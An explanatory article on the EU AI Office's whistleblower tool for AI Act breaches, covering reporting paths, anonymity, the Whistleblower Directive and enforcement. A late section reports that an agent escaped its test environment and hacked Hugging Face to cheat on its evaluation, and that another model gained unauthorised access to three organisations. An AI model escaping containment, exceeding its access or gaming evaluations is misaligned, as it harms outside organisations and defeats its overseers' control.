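# The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool for reporting AI Act breaches

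## What is the whistleblower tool, and how does a report pass through it?

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is an online channel for people who work for or with AI companies to report suspected breaches of the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened it on 24 November 2025. Reports go to the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the person reporting may stay anonymous throughout.

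The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies in stages from 2025. Many of its duties fall on providers, the companies or people that develop an AI model or system and place it on the EU market. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and a smaller group of systems. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted by the law firm Weil in *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025). The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

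The Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, requires member states to protect people who report breaches in listed areas of EU law. The list has included breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, when the directive began to limit what employers may do to people who report them. On the same day, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models against companies. People had been able to submit reports through the tool for eight months before either change took effect.

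Insiders can tell a regulator about problems that outsiders cannot see by testing a chatbot, such as a safety test that a company ran and left out of its paperwork, or a security hole that engineers have complained about for months. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argue that policymakers in this field often work with limited information and that insiders can fill the gap. Their evidence comes from finance, where tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. That figure shows how useful inside information can be to an authority, but it is a poor guide to how many reports the AI Office will receive, because the American programme pays rewards and the European tool does not.

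The AI Office's small size adds to its need for tips. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size cannot examine everything, and a good tip helps it decide where to start.

### How the tool came about

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety and security part of the Code of Practice publicly recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel. Providers of general-purpose AI models can use the Code, which is voluntary, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chairs and vice-chairs made their recommendation in a statement published with the text, which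 also listed whistleblower protection among the legal gaps that the Code could not fill. Their statement opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the part they drafted.

They asked for people who used the channel to have the same rights as people who report to a national authority, including deadlines for a response, the option of going public and clarity about trade secrets. They also asked for the channel to allow anonymous communication and for the AI Office to make sure that people knew about it. The tool that opened four months later meets the requests for anonymity and deadlines. Only legislation can settle the requests about going public and disclosing trade secrets.

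Before the tool launched, Koivula and Koch thought that people could probably report directly to EU authorities, but expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case on. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* similarly says that, before the announcement, nobody could be sure that insiders could safely report concerns about the largest models to the AI Office.

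The Commission had built similar channels before. In 2017 it opened one for competition law, with an email address, a phone number and an encrypted web form for anonymous reports of price-fixing cartels, as The Verge's *EU launches new tool for whistleblowers to report antitrust violations and cartels* described. It opened two more on 30 April 2024, according to AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*. One serves the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and disinformation on very large platforms, and the other the Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeeper" technology companies. The European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page for the Digital Markets Act invites people to submit memos, email exchanges, data metrics and internal research, by name or anonymously, in any of the EU's 24 official languages.

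The AI Act tool follows the same pattern on somewhat stricter terms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded to support insiders at AI companies, describes the main difference in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). It says the AI Office chose to adopt the confidentiality standards that the Directive imposes on national authorities, which no EU-level body had done before. AIWI discloses that it advised the AI Office on drafting the channel's policies, so it knows the channel well but is not a neutral source.

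### The path of a report

The European Commission reserves the tool for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. For example, an engineer at a company with a leading general-purpose model could use it if they believe the company's defences against theft are far weaker than the AI Act demands. Werner (2025), in *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations*, incorrectly wrote that the tool was open to "anyone", including external experts.

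The tool is open to a wide range of people with ties to an AI provider. *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025) quotes the Commission's list of frequently asked questions, which names current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers. An outside expert whom a provider hired to test a model would therefore qualify, but an academic who tested the same model independently would not. People can file a report wherever they work, including in the United States, though European law will not usually protect people there from retaliation by their employer.

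It is not entirely clear whether the whistleblower tool is open to people at deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work. The European Commission's page about ordinary complaints describes the tool as open to people connected to "providers or deployers", but the tool's own page mentions only providers. The AI Office also advises on whether the tool is the right channel, so someone at a deployer can ask before reporting.

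The engineer can mainly report a provider's internal practices that may breach the AI Act. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, lists the relevant rules as those on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The engineer's worry fits well, since Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity in a model with systemic risk as their example of a reportable breach. The Commission also invites reports of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. This invitation is broader than the Act, so the AI Office may welcome a report about something alarming that breaks no rule in the Act, and then find that it has no power to act on it.

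The Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), citing the Commission's announcement, says that the engineer can write the report in any official EU language and attach documents in any relevant format. The engineer does not need definite proof. All later communication goes through a secure inbox inside the tool, where the AI Office posts updates and questions and the engineer can answer without giving a name. This two-way link matters because a first report is rarely complete, and an authority that receives an anonymous letter cannot ask the writer which model, test or month they meant.

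The deadlines come next, and accounts of them differ. The fullest version is that of Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*:

- within seven working days, the AI Office confirms that it has received the report;
- within fourteen working days, it tells the person whether it is competent to handle the case;
- within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, it gives feedback on what it has done.

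AIWI gives the confirmation deadline as seven days, not seven working days, and the same three to six months for feedback. It mentions no separate deadline for the decision on competence. The difference is small, since seven working days take at least nine calendar days and fourteen take nearly three weeks. AIWI's shorter figure may come from the Directive, which sets a seven-day limit for a company's internal channel. Pingen's account is more detailed, so a person waiting for an answer is better off counting in working days.

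If the AI Office decides that it is not competent to handle a report, the case belongs with another authority, typically one in a member state. The two advocacy groups differ on what happens next. AIWI says the AI Office refers the case to the national channel, while Blueprint for Free Speech says it advises the person to send the report there. The difference is considerable for someone who wants to stay anonymous, because if the case is not referred, they must approach a new authority themselves, and not every national authority accepts anonymous reports. In both accounts, the AI Office needs the person's consent before it shares identifying information with a third party.

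If the matter falls within the AI Office's remit, the Office can look into it. The feedback due after three months concerns follow-up measures, so it need not include a verdict. An investigation of a large AI company could easily take longer than three months.

### What protects the person's identity

The tool lets people report anonymously, so that the AI Office does not know who they are, or confidentially, in which case the Office knows their identity but must not reveal it. A person can start anonymously and switch to confidential reporting later by giving their name, once they trust the people handling the report.

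The software comes from outside the Commission. The addresses that Latvijas Banka lists for the whistleblower tool and the complaints tool are both on the domain of Integrity Line, a commercial reporting platform. EQS Group makes the platform, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the company's copyright notice appears at the foot of the complaints tool. The Commission promises certified encryption. EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* states that the company and its data centres are certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. This certification is useful, but it covers a company's system of controls and cannot prove that a particular report is untraceable.

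According to AIWI, three designated AI Office staff members receive all the reports and must follow a written confidentiality policy. The European Commission says it also has documented internal procedures for protecting identities.

These protections are set out in writing, so a person whose name leaked could point to a specific promise that the AI Office had broken. But users cannot check whether the protections are followed in practice. EQS Group advertises "No IP logging, no metadata exposure", meaning that the platform does not record the internet address a report came from or reveal hidden data about the sender. Users cannot confirm this, or find out who else at the AI Office has read their report. AIWI approved of the design but wrote that it "cannot verify these protections in practice".

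The danger is more likely to come from outside the platform. Employers may monitor work email and devices, so Koivula and Koch advise people to use their own equipment even when they are only looking into their options. They consider it generally safer to photograph evidence on a work screen using a personal device with the Wi-Fi switched off than to take a screenshot, which the employer's software might detect. They also warn against removing or deleting files, because this can undermine a person's legal protection.

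An attached document can help identify the person who sent it. A file may contain its author's name or an editing history, and a phone photograph may record when and where somebody took it. Even a copy without this data narrows down the possible sources if only five people ever received the original. Encryption does not prevent this, because the clue is in the content, and the company may notice it as soon as the AI Office asks a question that only one of those five could have prompted. A person therefore needs to consider who else could have had a document before attaching it.

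### Two channels that require a name

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels, and people easily confuse them with the whistleblower tool. PPC Land quotes a Finnish lawyer who announced all three in the summer of 2026 as new. The whistleblower tool had by then been open for about eight months. The channels differ in who may use them and what they cover:

| | Whistleblower tool | Complaints tool | Channel for downstream providers |
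|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies whose AI system runs on another company's general-purpose model |
| Subject | General-purpose models, and AI systems under the AI Office | AI systems under the AI Office only | Rules for general-purpose models only (Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act) |
| Identity | Anonymous if the person wishes | Name and contact details | Name and contact details |
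| Form | Web form with secure inbox | Web form | Signed form, by email |

The complaints tool is based on Article 85 of the AI Act. The European Commission asks for a detailed description and the country where the incident occurred, and issues a reference number for later correspondence. It treats complaints confidentially, and may pass one to a national authority if the complainant has agreed beforehand.

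The other channel dates from 31 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds on someone else's model can use it to allege, for instance, that the supplier has withheld technical information the Act entitles the company to. PPC Land reports that, under the privacy statement, the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the accused party can obtain access to the file to defend itself. Complaining is therefore a commercial risk for a small firm whose product depends on the supplier, and the firm should assume that the supplier will find out.

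None of the three forms is meant for an independent researcher who concludes from outside that a provider has skipped its risk assessment. The researcher has no professional connection to the company and is not a downstream provider. The complaints tool is open to everyone else, but it excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties. This gap may be why it is tempting to think, mistakenly, that "anyone" can use the whistleblower tool.

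## What legal protection does a person who reports have?

The tool can keep a person's name secret, but an employer may still work out who reported, and then the person needs legal protection. Since 2 August 2026, that protection has come from the Whistleblower Directive. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Recital 172, in the Act's preamble, gives the reason that whistleblowers on the AI Act should have protection under EU law.

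Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a year later than some of the duties it helps to enforce. Article 113 of the Act sets that date as the default and gives certain parts their own dates. The European Commission lists some of the prohibitions and the rules for general-purpose models among the parts that started earlier, with the duties on providers of those models starting in August 2025. Article 87 is in a chapter on market surveillance and remedies that has no special date, so the default applies. The delay looks like a side effect of that default, since neither Article 87 nor recital 172 gives a reason for it.

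### What the Directive provides

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) provides the protection. Article 4 covers people who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and suppliers' staff. The same protection applies after a job has ended and before it begins, so it covers an applicant who learns of a breach at an interview. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report, and "facilitators", who help the person to make it. Koivula and Koch point out that only individuals count as facilitators, which leaves out the organisations that advise whistleblowers.

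Article 6 sets two conditions for protection. The person must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. They must also have used one of the Directive's routes: a report inside the company, a report to an authority or, in narrower circumstances, a disclosure to the public. They don't have to prove that a breach occurred, because reasonable suspicion is enough, including suspicion that a breach is very likely to happen or that the company is trying to conceal one. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) notes that motive is irrelevant. An engineer who reports out of anger at a missed promotion keeps the protection if the grounds are sound. A person who knowingly reports false information has no protection, and Article 23 requires member states to penalise them.

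Article 6 also gives someone who reports anonymously and is later identified the same protection as someone who signed their report. It protects people who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority.

This equal treatment covers the person's protection, but not the way the AI Office handles the report. Article 16 forbids national authorities to reveal who reported, or anything from which that could be deduced, to anyone except the staff who deal with reports. They may make an exception only if the person explicitly agrees, or if the law requires it in an investigation or court case, and they must normally warn the person first. These duties bind member states and their authorities, whereas the AI Office follows similar rules because it has promised to.

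Article 10 of the EU Whistleblower Directive lets people report a breach directly to an authority or report it inside the company first. Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person believes there is no risk of retaliation.

The conditions for protection are stricter for a person who goes public. Article 15 protects someone who first reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. It also protects someone who goes public at once because they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

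The three-month rule does not clearly cover reports made through the tool. The Directive defines an external report as one made to a "competent authority", and a competent authority as a national one. Article 6(4) probably extends the rule to reports made to the AI Office, but no provision expressly entitles someone to talk to the press after three months of silence from the Office. The experts who drafted the safety part of the Code of Practice had asked for users of an AI Office channel to have that option. Until a court settles the point, a person who may want to go public later would be wise to report to a national authority as well.

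Article 19 bans retaliation in any form, including threats and attempts. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, bad references, industry blacklists, harm to someone's reputation on social media and psychiatric referrals.

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so Article 21 shifts part of the burden of proof to them. If the engineer reports in September, receives a damaging performance review in November and goes to court, they must show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the review was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for it. A person who reported anonymously therefore needs a way to show later that they made the report, such as access to the tool's inbox. The employer is also likely to argue that it could not have retaliated because it did not know who had reported.

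Under Article 21, a person who breaks a non-disclosure agreement by reporting also incurs no liability if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who sends the AI Office an internal audit showing the security weakness would probably meet this condition, but one who attaches the model's entire source code might not. The same defence works against lawsuits over defamation, copyright or trade secrets, and under Article 24 an employer cannot remove it by contract. The Directive does not excuse someone who committed a crime to get the information, for example by hacking into a colleague's account.

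### Did anyone have protection before August 2026?

For its first eight months, the tool accepted reports that the Directive did not clearly cover. According to the Law Society Gazette, the Commission announced at the launch that protection against retaliation would extend to AI Act reports only from 2 August 2026. The Commission also warned, in an FAQ quoted by Creatives Unite, that people had no legal protection if their employer retaliated because a report broke a non-disclosure agreement. Pingen describes confidentiality as the main safeguard until August 2026.

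The Commission allowed that a report might already qualify for protection if it also concerned product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security, all of which the Directive covered. AIWI argued that the Directive covered every breach of the AI Act from the start, because the Act is itself a product safety law.

AIWI has a point that the Act resembles product safety law. Germany's law implementing the Act, for example, refers to inspection powers from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which authorities also use to police ordinary products. The comparison fits AI systems better than general-purpose models, whose providers have some duties, such as having a copyright policy, that have little to do with product safety.

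Product safety is one of the ten areas listed in Article 2 of the Directive, but a breach must also fall within the scope of an EU act set out in the Annex. The Annex's product safety entry names several laws, but not the AI Act. It also refers to the lists of product legislation in Regulation 2019/1020, so the AI Act could have been covered indirectly if its drafters had added it to those lists. They did not amend either the Directive or Regulation 2019/1020, as neither is among the nine amended laws named in the Act's full title. The EU has updated the Directive for other laws, including the Digital Markets Act in 2022 and the regulation on crypto-assets in 2023. Article 87 of the AI Act would also have been largely unnecessary if the Directive had already covered the Act.

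AIWI might have done better to rely on the part of Article 2 that separately covers breaches "relating to the internal market", since the AI Act is largely an internal market law. But most EU rules for business are internal market laws in some sense, and if that were enough to bring a law under Article 2, the European Parliament and Council would hardly have needed a long annex of individual acts.

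The Commission therefore had the better reading of the text. People who relied on AIWI's reading were not necessarily unprotected, because the test in Article 6 is whether a person had reasonable grounds to believe that their information fell within the Directive's scope. Someone who had taken legal advice and reported in good faith could have argued that they had such grounds. This would have been harder to argue because the Commission had said the opposite in its material on the tool.

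### Why protection still depends on national law

An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires member states to write their own laws, a step known as transposition. An employee who loses their job normally relies on those national laws in court. Article 87 extends the Directive to the AI Act, but most of the Directive's provisions begin with some version of "Member States shall". If a country's whistleblower law contains a fixed list of EU acts, it is safest to add the AI Act to it. A country whose law already covers breaches of any legal obligation has less to do. Koivula and Koch expected some states to be late.

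Germany's whistleblower act has covered breaches of the AI Act since 29 July 2026, four days before Article 87 began to apply. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July 2026, added these breaches as a new number 10 in section 2(1) of the act. The law firm CMS's *AI update for employers* describes a government draft of August 2025 that proposed the addition because of Article 87. The update advised employers to prepare their internal channels for reports about matters such as prohibited practices and flaws in high-risk systems.

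Adding the AI Act to the list does not fix other weaknesses in a national law, and the Commission found many in its July 2024 report on transposition. According to Nowers and Terracol, some states had narrowed the range of people or breaches their laws covered, some had restricted direct reports to authorities, and some had made protection depend on the person's motive, which the Directive does not allow. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* reported in April 2026 that all 27 states had passed laws but none fully complied. The Commission had taken several states to court for being late, but had not yet taken enforcement action over the content of their laws.

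*Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) summarises the reviews behind this judgement. In one, the Government Accountability Project (a US advocacy group) and the Whistleblowing International Network (which also published Nowers's article) scored each country against twenty best-practice standards. The average score was 14.2, and scores ranged from 10 to 18. A country can miss some of these standards without breaching the Directive. The Directive itself met only about 16 of 20 such criteria in a 2021 assessment by the International Bar Association.

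The review put compliance at about 91% for broad bans on retaliation, but non-compliance at 50% for full compensation and 44% for interim relief, which can protect a person's position while a case is running. A separate review by Transparency International found that many laws copy the Directive's rule on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden actually moves to the employer. It also found differences in penalties that are hard to defend, from €15 in one place to €1 million in another. An engineer can therefore expect the law in most countries to forbid dismissing them for reporting, but has much less reason to expect a quick remedy or full compensation for their losses.

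The Commission is evaluating the Directive, but missed the 17 December 2025 deadline that Article 27 set for its report. Its public consultation ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026, and Nowers, writing in April, expected the final report by the end of the year. Nowers and Terracol worry that the evaluation will lead to weaker rules. They expect businesses to ask, for instance, that the threshold for requiring an internal reporting channel be raised from 50 workers to 250. This change would not affect the AI Office's tool, but many smaller AI companies would no longer need an internal channel.

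Others want the Directive to cover more. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, gathered evidence for the evaluation in five countries. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* warns that if the law protects people only in certain fields, they may be unsure whether they are covered and may decide not to report. The argument over product safety supports this warning, since an engineer worried about security had to study an annex to find out whether the law protected them.

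### An engineer in Dublin

Suppose the engineer works in Dublin under an Irish contract. Their employer provides a model with systemic risk, and they believe it protects the model so poorly that an outsider could steal it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for such models. The example assumes the model is on the EU market, because the legal position is less clear for a model that a company uses only internally.

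In January 2026, the engineer's protection depended on where they reported. Ireland's whistleblower law, the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014, revised to October 2023), covers a failure to comply with "any legal obligation" except one under the worker's own contract. The AI Act's duties counted as such obligations once they applied, without further Irish legislation. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, confirms that the duties on providers were already part of Irish law and that the bill would mainly set up the authorities to enforce them. The engineer could therefore make a protected report to the employer in January.

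They could also turn to an Irish authority. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet named a body to receive reports about AI, but the Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepted external reports and helped people find out before reporting whether they would qualify for protection.

In January, the engineer had firmer protection for telling their employer than for using the tool to tell the AI Office, the regulator responsible for the model. Under the Law Reform Commission's current text of the Irish act, section 7B protects a report to an EU body only if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within the scope of the Directive. If the weak security also exposed users' personal data, the engineer had a good case, because the Directive already covered data protection. If only the model itself was at risk, they would have needed something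 like AIWI's argument. They could also have been protected if they met the act's separate conditions for disclosures "in other cases".

In September 2026, Article 87 removes most of this difficulty because the Directive now applies to breaches of the AI Act. The engineer has reasonable grounds to believe that a report about Article 55 falls within the Directive's scope. If the employer dismisses the engineer for reporting, the engineer can rely on the Irish rules against dismissal and penalisation, and on immunity from civil claims, including claims for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

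An employer might still object that the revised Irish act defines a breach by reference to the Directive's Annex, which does not mention the AI Act. The objection looks weak, since Article 87 applies directly in Ireland and Irish courts must read national law in line with EU law where they can. Ireland could remove the doubt by amending the act, as Germany did with its own. The law firm RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* reports that the Irish government's plans require authorities to accept complaints about the AI Act, with whistleblower protection under the Directive.

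The AI Office can also do more with the September report, because it began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The engineer's protection does not depend on whether the AI Office uses its new powers.

An engineer who reported through the tool in January, but whose employer finds out only in the autumn, is less clearly protected. Article 87 has no transitional rule for earlier reports, and protection under section 7B appears to depend on what the worker had reason to believe when they reported. The engineer can submit the information again and gain the newer protection for the second report, but the employer may then argue that it acted because of the first.

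## What can the AI Office do with a report?

The AI Office can act on a report only if it enforces the rule that the company may have broken. Its authority is widest over general-purpose AI models. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of their providers, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers. If the engineer in Dublin tells an Irish authority about a poorly protected model, the case still has to reach the Commission before anyone can fine the company under these rules.

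Article 53 sets the duties for all general-purpose models. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation and cybersecurity. The European Commission's list of these risks includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Insiders can probably help most with Article 55, since anyone can check some Article 53 duties, such as whether a company has published a training summary.

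The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, the products that companies build around models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, changed which systems the Office supervises. Since 2 August 2026, these have been systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office's remit also includes systems built by another company in the model provider's corporate group. It excludes AI in products that have their own safety laws, certain high-risk systems, and systems for law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions.

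ChatGPT falls within the AI Office's remit for two reasons. OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model, and, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. A national authority would normally be responsible for a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on OpenAI's model.

Lawmakers have delayed key rules on high-risk systems, so a practice that will break them later may be lawful today. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025. Someone reporting on an older model should therefore say when the company released it and whether newer models share the problem.

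### How a tip can become a case

The Act does not require the AI Office to open a case when it receives a tip. The Office can use the tip when it monitors providers' compliance under Article 89. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing force, starting with requests for documents and information under Article 91. In the Dublin case, the Office could ask the provider for its security plans and the results of any audits.

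A provider that ignores such a request, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. If the company's reply leaves out an audit that the engineer has read, the omission may also be a breach, and the engineer can report it through the same inbox. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). It could question several members of a security team without revealing that one of them had already contacted the AI Office.

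The AI Office can also evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets the rules for this and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission can demand access to the model's source code, the servers that host it and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may also appoint independent experts. The Commission must specify in its decision which tools and components it wants, and an insider can tell it which ones matter.

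Article 93 then allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures based on an apparent breach, without waiting for a full investigation. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. A tip with good documents could matter most here, because the Commission would have to make its case quickly.

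Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. Someone who left a company two years ago may therefore still have useful evidence, if the duty already applied at the time.

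A whistleblower has no formal part in these proceedings. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider before closing the case. The implementing regulation does not mention whistleblowers, so it gives them no such right, and they can expect only the feedback that the AI Office promises.

### What companies tell their staff

The AI Office will receive few tips if workers don't know they can report. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice, in the chapter for models with systemic risk, signatories should promote a healthy risk culture. Examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower protection policy every year, making the policy easy to find (for instance, on the company's website), and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks.

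These are examples of good practice, so a signatory that keeps its policy private has not necessarily broken the Code. The measure also concerns the company's own policy, so a company could follow it without mentioning the AI Office's tool.

Little is public about what companies do in practice. In July 2025, the month the Code appeared, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies it graded to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The index came out before the tool opened and before the AI Office could enforce anything, so it is weak evidence of how companies behave now.

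### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the topics included how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

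The engineer's concern about theft is on this list. Broad requests like these can help hide a source, because a company asked about security has less reason to suspect a tip if its competitors received the same question.

By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that the agent did this to cheat on its evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily before the Commission's demand, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI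 must remain under human direction’* (2026).

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations may follow. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some October headlines had already described the companies as under investigation, which was only loosely true.

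None of these accounts links any step to a whistleblower. The questions about the break-ins have another obvious source, since both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. People may still have used the tool, because the AI Office would have good reason to keep quiet about a tip. The Commission's announcement of 3 August describes the tool but doesn't include the number of reports received. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether people are using it.

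Insiders could help in these cases by reporting incidents that a company has left out. When the Commission asks a company how many incidents it has had, it otherwise mostly has to trust the answer. The Commission's independent scientific advisers worry that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

### Does the Act cover testing and internal use?

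Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

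A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison fits the text poorly, though it is appealing as policy. Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has released the model or put it into service, and does not mention where a test's effects are felt. The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on sale or in regular use. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models involved the company's flagship, which raises the question of whether it was already available. The Commission could also argue that a company failed to assess risks properly during internal research, a possibility that Bloomberg's sources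 raised. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that for models the Act covers, Article 55 and the Code require providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. On this view, a company that skips a safety test in March may be held responsible for it when it releases the model in June.

A company may let its staff use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Pistillo argues that the Act could often apply even to purely internal use. The Act treats a system as put into service when a provider supplies it for its own use in the EU, and recital 97 says that a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. If a company's engineers in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent every day, the Act could cover both the agent and its model.

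There are serious arguments against this reading. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, as covering work such as experiments on how models function, but not research to improve a product. This distinction is hard to apply when the same research may shape the next model, and Pistillo regards the whole question of internal use as open. *Position* (2025), a paper on what the research exemptions mean for AI conferences, also finds them vague and notes that part of the exemption for models with systemic risk appears only in recitals, which are not binding.

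An insider does not have to settle this dispute before reporting. To show that they had reasonable grounds, they can cite the Commission's view that the Act covers some incidents during testing. Their grounds are strongest if the model is already on the EU market, and weakest if it has never left a test environment and no one uses it for ordinary work. In cases between these two, the report should give the facts that determine whether the Act applies, such as whether staff in the EU use the model, what they use it for and whether customers' products depend on it.

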